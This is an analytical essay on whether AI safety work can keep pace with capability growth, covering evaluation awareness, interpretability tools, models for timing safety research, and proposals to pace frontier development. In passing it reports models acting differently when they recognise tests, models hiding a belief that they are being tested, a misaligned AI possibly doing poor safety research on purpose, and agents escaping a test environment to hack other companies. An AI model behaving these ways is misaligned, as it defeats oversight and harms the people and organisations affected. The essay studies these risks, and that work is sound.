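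Tests become less informative if models recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from a method that examines a model's internal activity during audits. The method counts the cases in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. The share of such cases was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

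Suppose models never misbehave when influenced by thinking they are in a test, and the cases are otherwise alike. If the share of cases influenced this way rose from 32 to 43 per cent, measured misbehaviour would fall by about 16 per cent with no real improvement. That is enough to explain a small gain between two models, but not a fall to nearly zero. Measured misbehaviour could also rise, since a model that thinks nothing is real might be more reckless. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

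One earlier clue comes from the development of Opus 4.5, when Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests. According to Leike, the model then recognised tests much less often and was much less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that test awareness had played a fairly minor part in the progress of 2025. That conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are more capable and more often react to being tested.

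Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons within one company. Companies often test different things, and even when they use the same test, they may run different versions or settings (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*).

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might keep the required effort from rising. Hubinger expects more capable models to get better at looking aligned, but sees no similar reason for them to get better at hiding their thoughts from someone who can inspect them directly.

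Anthropic's interpretability team now works with more urgency, partly because an easier way to monitor models, reading their written reasoning, is getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings are direct signs that the required effort rises with capability, though only for people who rely on written reasoning.

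The team had long aimed to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into parts and explaining how they interact. This proved difficult, and Lindsey says the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

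*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translators. A model represents each piece of information internally as a long list of numbers. One AI turns the list into a written description, and a second AI tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate recovery, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

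That training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could be useful to the second AI and still mislead a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two leading teams therefore found complete understanding harder than they had hoped, but it may always have been that hard. To show that it gets harder as models become more capable, researchers would have to apply the same method to weaker and stronger models and compare the results.

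In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a more hopeful comparison. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the model's design and in the tools of the time. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also thinks that people can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

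Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, a neuron in a large model may be no harder to understand than one in a small model, but a large model has many more neurons, and people would still have to work out what they do together. The total human work would rise with the size of the model unless AI can do most of the interpretation.

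## When to do AI safety work, and whether to slow AI progress instead

If AI needs more safety work as it becomes more capable, people can try to do the work sooner, or slow the growth in capability so that the work can catch up. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt examined when to do the work, a year after his essay on problems of unknown difficulty. By late 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing ways to limit the pace of AI development.

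### Early and late scenarios

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for two scenarios. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives "soon", within 20 years. In the other it arrives "later", 20 to 70 years away. For either scenario:

value of extra work = p × n / r

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n is how relevant present work would be to it, compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. The divisor r is the total relevant work people will have done on the problem by the time they need the solution.

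The one-over-resources rule usually divides by the work done so far. Cotton-Barratt divided by the eventual total because the chance of success by a deadline depends on all the work people do before it. If the total will reach 10,000 units by the deadline, an extra unit today adds only a ten-thousandth to that total, even if people have done 100 units so far.

This favours the early scenario. If AI comes late, many more people, in a richer world, will have decades to work on its safety, whereas if it comes soon, only the people already available can help, so each contributes a larger share.

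Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Eventual total work, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work for early AI was worth about three times as much as one for late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

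That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much other people do later, whereas Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes a strong effect. Work on each problem grows exponentially, so someone who raises the total by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls and however large the total is by then. The value of extra work is therefore divided by the work done so far, because a smaller total takes less work to raise by 1 per cent. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

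Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither scenario was several orders of magnitude more important than the other, and that people were perhaps neglecting the early AI scenario. He suspected that they disliked spending twenty years on work that would probably look like a waste afterwards.

The estimates can't support much more than that. The lowest estimates together give 0.12 in the first model, and the highest give 153. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of work were equally useful regardless of how much others did, the eventual total would drop out of the first model too, and the model would favor work for late AI by three to one.

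### Which work to do first

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* which kinds of work people should do early. The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

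Other work is better done early. The sooner someone corrects a mistaken strategy, the less effort is wasted, and people who train early have longer to use their skills. Recruits can bring in more recruits, so an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much this last point matters.

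For the decade after 2014, Ord recommended more work on strategy, skills and growth, with most research on specific risks coming later. Early research could still be worthwhile if it helped show which risks were real or gave the field academic credibility.

This advice depended on having plenty of time. If a movement grows by 25 per cent a year, one hour of recruiting takes about 21 years to grow into a hundred hours.

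### What has changed since 2015

Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median date was 2050. Those dates, like Cotton-Barratt's estimates, are now mainly of historical interest. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

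The median ratio of 0.22 amounts to an 18 per cent chance of early AI, given that AI arrives within the 70 years. Someone who now thinks both scenarios equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1. The first model then gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour work for early AI. With the other medians unchanged, the second model favours this work once the probability of early AI exceeds 25 per cent.

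The other medians have probably changed too, though. Much safety research now concerns current AI systems, so the early scenario may no longer be the neglected one. If it has already received twice as much work as the late scenario, then under the second model further work on it is more valuable only if its probability is above two thirds.

Ord's considerations also carry different weights when time is short. Researchers understand the problem better because they can test ideas on systems that are already powerful. Recruiting has less time to pay off, since growth of 25 per cent a year only doubles a movement in three years. Research that must be done in sequence becomes more urgent. Ord's examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, which matters far more with three years to go than with 30.

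But nobody knows how much time is left. Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence cannot settle when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work for different dates.

Cotton-Barratt's first model can help with such a portfolio, because he allowed the boundary between soon and later to move. Suppose total safety work doubles every three years. The total will then be eight times as large at a deadline 12 years away as at one three years away. Even if the later deadline is four times as likely, a unit of work for the earlier one is worth twice as much as an equally relevant unit for the later one.

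### What a moving target adds

If the effort a problem requires grows over time, that growth does not by itself favour early or late work, because the growth factor cancels out of the marginal return unless effort has fallen hopelessly behind. The best time to work depends more on what happens to the work between now and the deadline.

Suppose the deadline is T years away, finished work goes out of date at a yearly rate δ, and each piece of work attracts more work at a yearly rate a. Then:

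useful work at the deadline from one unit today = e^((a − δ)T)

Somebody could instead invest the money at interest rate i and buy e^(iT) units just before the deadline. Working now is better if a is greater than δ + i.

For example, the deadline might be ten years away, with work losing value at 10 per cent a year and invested money earning 5 per cent. If early work attracts no further work, a unit done today leaves 0.37 useful units, while the invested money buys 1.65, about four and a half times as much. If early work attracts more work at 20 per cent a year, it leads to 2.7 useful units, which is more than waiting produces. With only two years to go, the two choices differ much less in either case.

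If safety work stays useful, draws no new people into the field and takes the same resources whenever it is done, a unit done today contributes exactly as much by a fixed deadline as one done a month before that deadline. Knowing the deadline therefore does not by itself favour early or late work. But a field cannot leave everything to the end, because it cannot hire and train all its researchers in the last year.

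Uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to start early. If the deadline has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, someone who saves money for three years has only a 51 per cent chance of being able to spend it before the deadline.

The rates differ between kinds of safety work. A test for one model's known faults may be obsolete within a year, so it makes little sense to develop one long in advance. A method that works on every model, or a course that trains new researchers, can keep its value for longer, unless the sudden jump in difficulty described earlier occurs.

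### Comparing researchers with AI progress

When the effort a safety problem requires keeps growing, safety work has to grow faster to catch up. The number of researchers is a rough measure of that work. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, which is growth of about 26 per cent a year. Roughly 500 more worked on governance and other non-technical questions. The estimate is more than a year old and relies on guesses about who counts as a safety researcher inside the large companies. Spending is even harder to compare, since one computing budget can pay for both safety research and products.

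Measures of AI progress have risen much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to the early 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

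A third measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. Cotra and Denain found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

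People disagree about the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's suspicion that the cause is a measurement artefact. Two broader indices of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised in December that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens (the pieces of text they write).

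Nobody knows how much extra safety work a given fall in loss requires, so dividing the growth in researchers by the fall in loss would not show whether the field is keeping up. If every fall of 0.1 doubled the required effort, the recent trend would nearly triple the requirement each year, and a field growing by 26 per cent would quickly fall behind. If every fall of 0.1 raised the requirement by 10 per cent, it would grow by only 16 per cent a year, and the field would be gaining.

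The scale is also misleading. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 in loss is a 14 per cent fall in perplexity, but this doesn't mean the model is 14 per cent more capable or dangerous.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. If we used loss to judge how much safety work a model needs, we would conclude that o3 needed no more than GPT-4o. Counts of researchers leave out a lot too, including how much work each person gets done with AI.

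### When AI does the safety research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed using AI to help with safety in two 2025 essays, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* AI can speed up both capability and safety research, and Carlsmith hoped for a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to help greatly with safety but cannot yet overpower people. How well this works depends on whether people can judge the results. They can check an experiment more easily than a conceptual argument about systems that don't exist yet. A misaligned AI might also do poor safety research on purpose.

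Faster safety research helps only if it speeds up relative to capability research. The amount of safety work done per step in capability is multiplied by:

speed-up of safety research / speed-up of capability progress

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of AI research and development. Safety research would also have to go twice as fast to achieve as much per step of AI progress as before. If it went only one and a half times as fast, it would achieve a quarter less per step, even though researchers would be producing more each year.

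Safety research could easily gain less from AI labour than capability research, since much of it aims to keep people in control, and they have to understand the results. If people must do a third of the work, even unlimited AI labour can make the whole at most three times as fast. But capability research may run short of computing power for its experiments. Davidson thinks such bottlenecks could still appear, and they would slow capability research more than any safety work that needs fewer experiments.

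Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The group calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

### When a delay is worth more than extra research

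Suppose a certain AI capability will be dangerous unless people have finished the safety work it requires. Delaying it by t years leaves that requirement unchanged and gives researchers more time. If they do b units of work a year, then:

extra work before the capability arrives = b × t

The delay is worth more than a grant if the grant would pay for fewer than b × t units of equally useful research. With 600 researchers, a three-month delay is worth 150 researcher-years. This assumes that the researchers keep working during the delay and can make progress before the capability exists.

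In the earlier example, each doubling of total effort adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. If total effort doubles every three years, a three-month delay allows a twelfth of a doubling, which adds about 0.8 points. To get the same gain without a delay, funders would have to raise the eventual total by about 6 per cent.

A delay can do more when the safety work has to keep pace with AI at every date. If the required effort doubles every year, freezing capability for three months avoids a quarter of a doubling. This raises the chance that safety measures are good enough at each later date by 2.5 percentage points, as much as 19 per cent more total effort would. The gain lasts only if capability does not catch up afterwards.

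The same arithmetic applies to safety work that speeds up capability. Training AI from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. If a project adds 1 per cent to total safety work in a field that doubles every three years, researchers would have added that much in about 16 days anyway. The project does more harm than good if it brings the dangerous capability forward by more than that. Such work can still be justified, but its promoters have to compare the two effects.

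Delay also has drawbacks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers what is best for people who are already alive, rather than how to minimise existential risk. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year. In the extreme case where superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay saves lives only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. In the running example, a year's delay lowers that chance by 3.3 points, which would easily justify it, but if the field doubled only every 20 years, the reduction would be just 0.5 points. Counting future generations as well changes the comparison again, since they would lose everything in a catastrophe.

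If only one developer slows down, it delays a capability by no more than its lead. A company that stops for a year when its nearest rival is three months behind delays the capability by at most three months, and then gives up its influence over how the rival handles that capability.

### Proposals to pace AI development

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave this competition as their reason for asking governments to act. Companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that becomes necessary.

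OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. He also said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

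In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), supports slowing AI progress but opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. His proposed law includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The purpose is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding.

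Such a wait could help safety research by slowing capability progress and by letting safety researchers use the new model while capability researchers still use the old one. For those weeks, AI would speed up safety research more than capability research.

Lifland's group estimated that if the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. The waits don't simply add up from one model to the next, because developers can continue their research with the older models.

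Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is less dismissive, partly because the company will get practice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. Lifland's group estimates that holding back one pretraining run for six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

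Critics also dispute how much time is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland's group thinks very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research now and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei's proposal makes more sense than the group's if the remaining safety work needs months and careful practice rather than years.

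### Limits tied to safety progress

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity to help set the limits. Developers would stay below a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

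A waiting period ends after a fixed time, whether or not the safety work is finished, whereas Pachocki's limit lasts until the work is done. Nobody would need to know in advance how much work that is, a considerable advantage when estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. But the milestone for lifting the limit has to be a good test of safety, and models that recognise when they are being tested can make the results misleading.

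The limit also has to use the right measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and as Lorica explains, a cap on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods.

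Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the best models improved overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not be, especially once a cap leaves companies no other way to improve their models.

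Even half speed would be a large change compared with the other measures. The next table converts each delay into a gain in the chance of success, using the running example with total safety effort doubling every three years. For the cap, it assumes a capability that would otherwise arrive in two years.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run held back six weeks | 2–3 days | 0.02–0.03 points |
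| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | 0.13 points |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 0.6 points |
| Perplexity cap, at Ivanov's central estimate | Up to 22 months | Up to 6 points |

The size of the gains depends on the example's made-up range of difficulties, but the ratios between the gains depend only on the delays, which are rough estimates.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the cap. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

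They also worry about an "overhang", meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. Under a cap, companies would keep discovering better training methods. If someone stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend. OpenAI's loss figures may show an example of such a jump. If gw is right, two years of unused research caused the sudden fall in early 2026.

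A delay can still be useful even if it creates an overhang, because safety researchers keep the work they did in the meantime, provided it still applies to the new systems. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They support Pachocki's proposal on balance, but would prefer to limit research on better training methods as well, so that less unused progress builds up.
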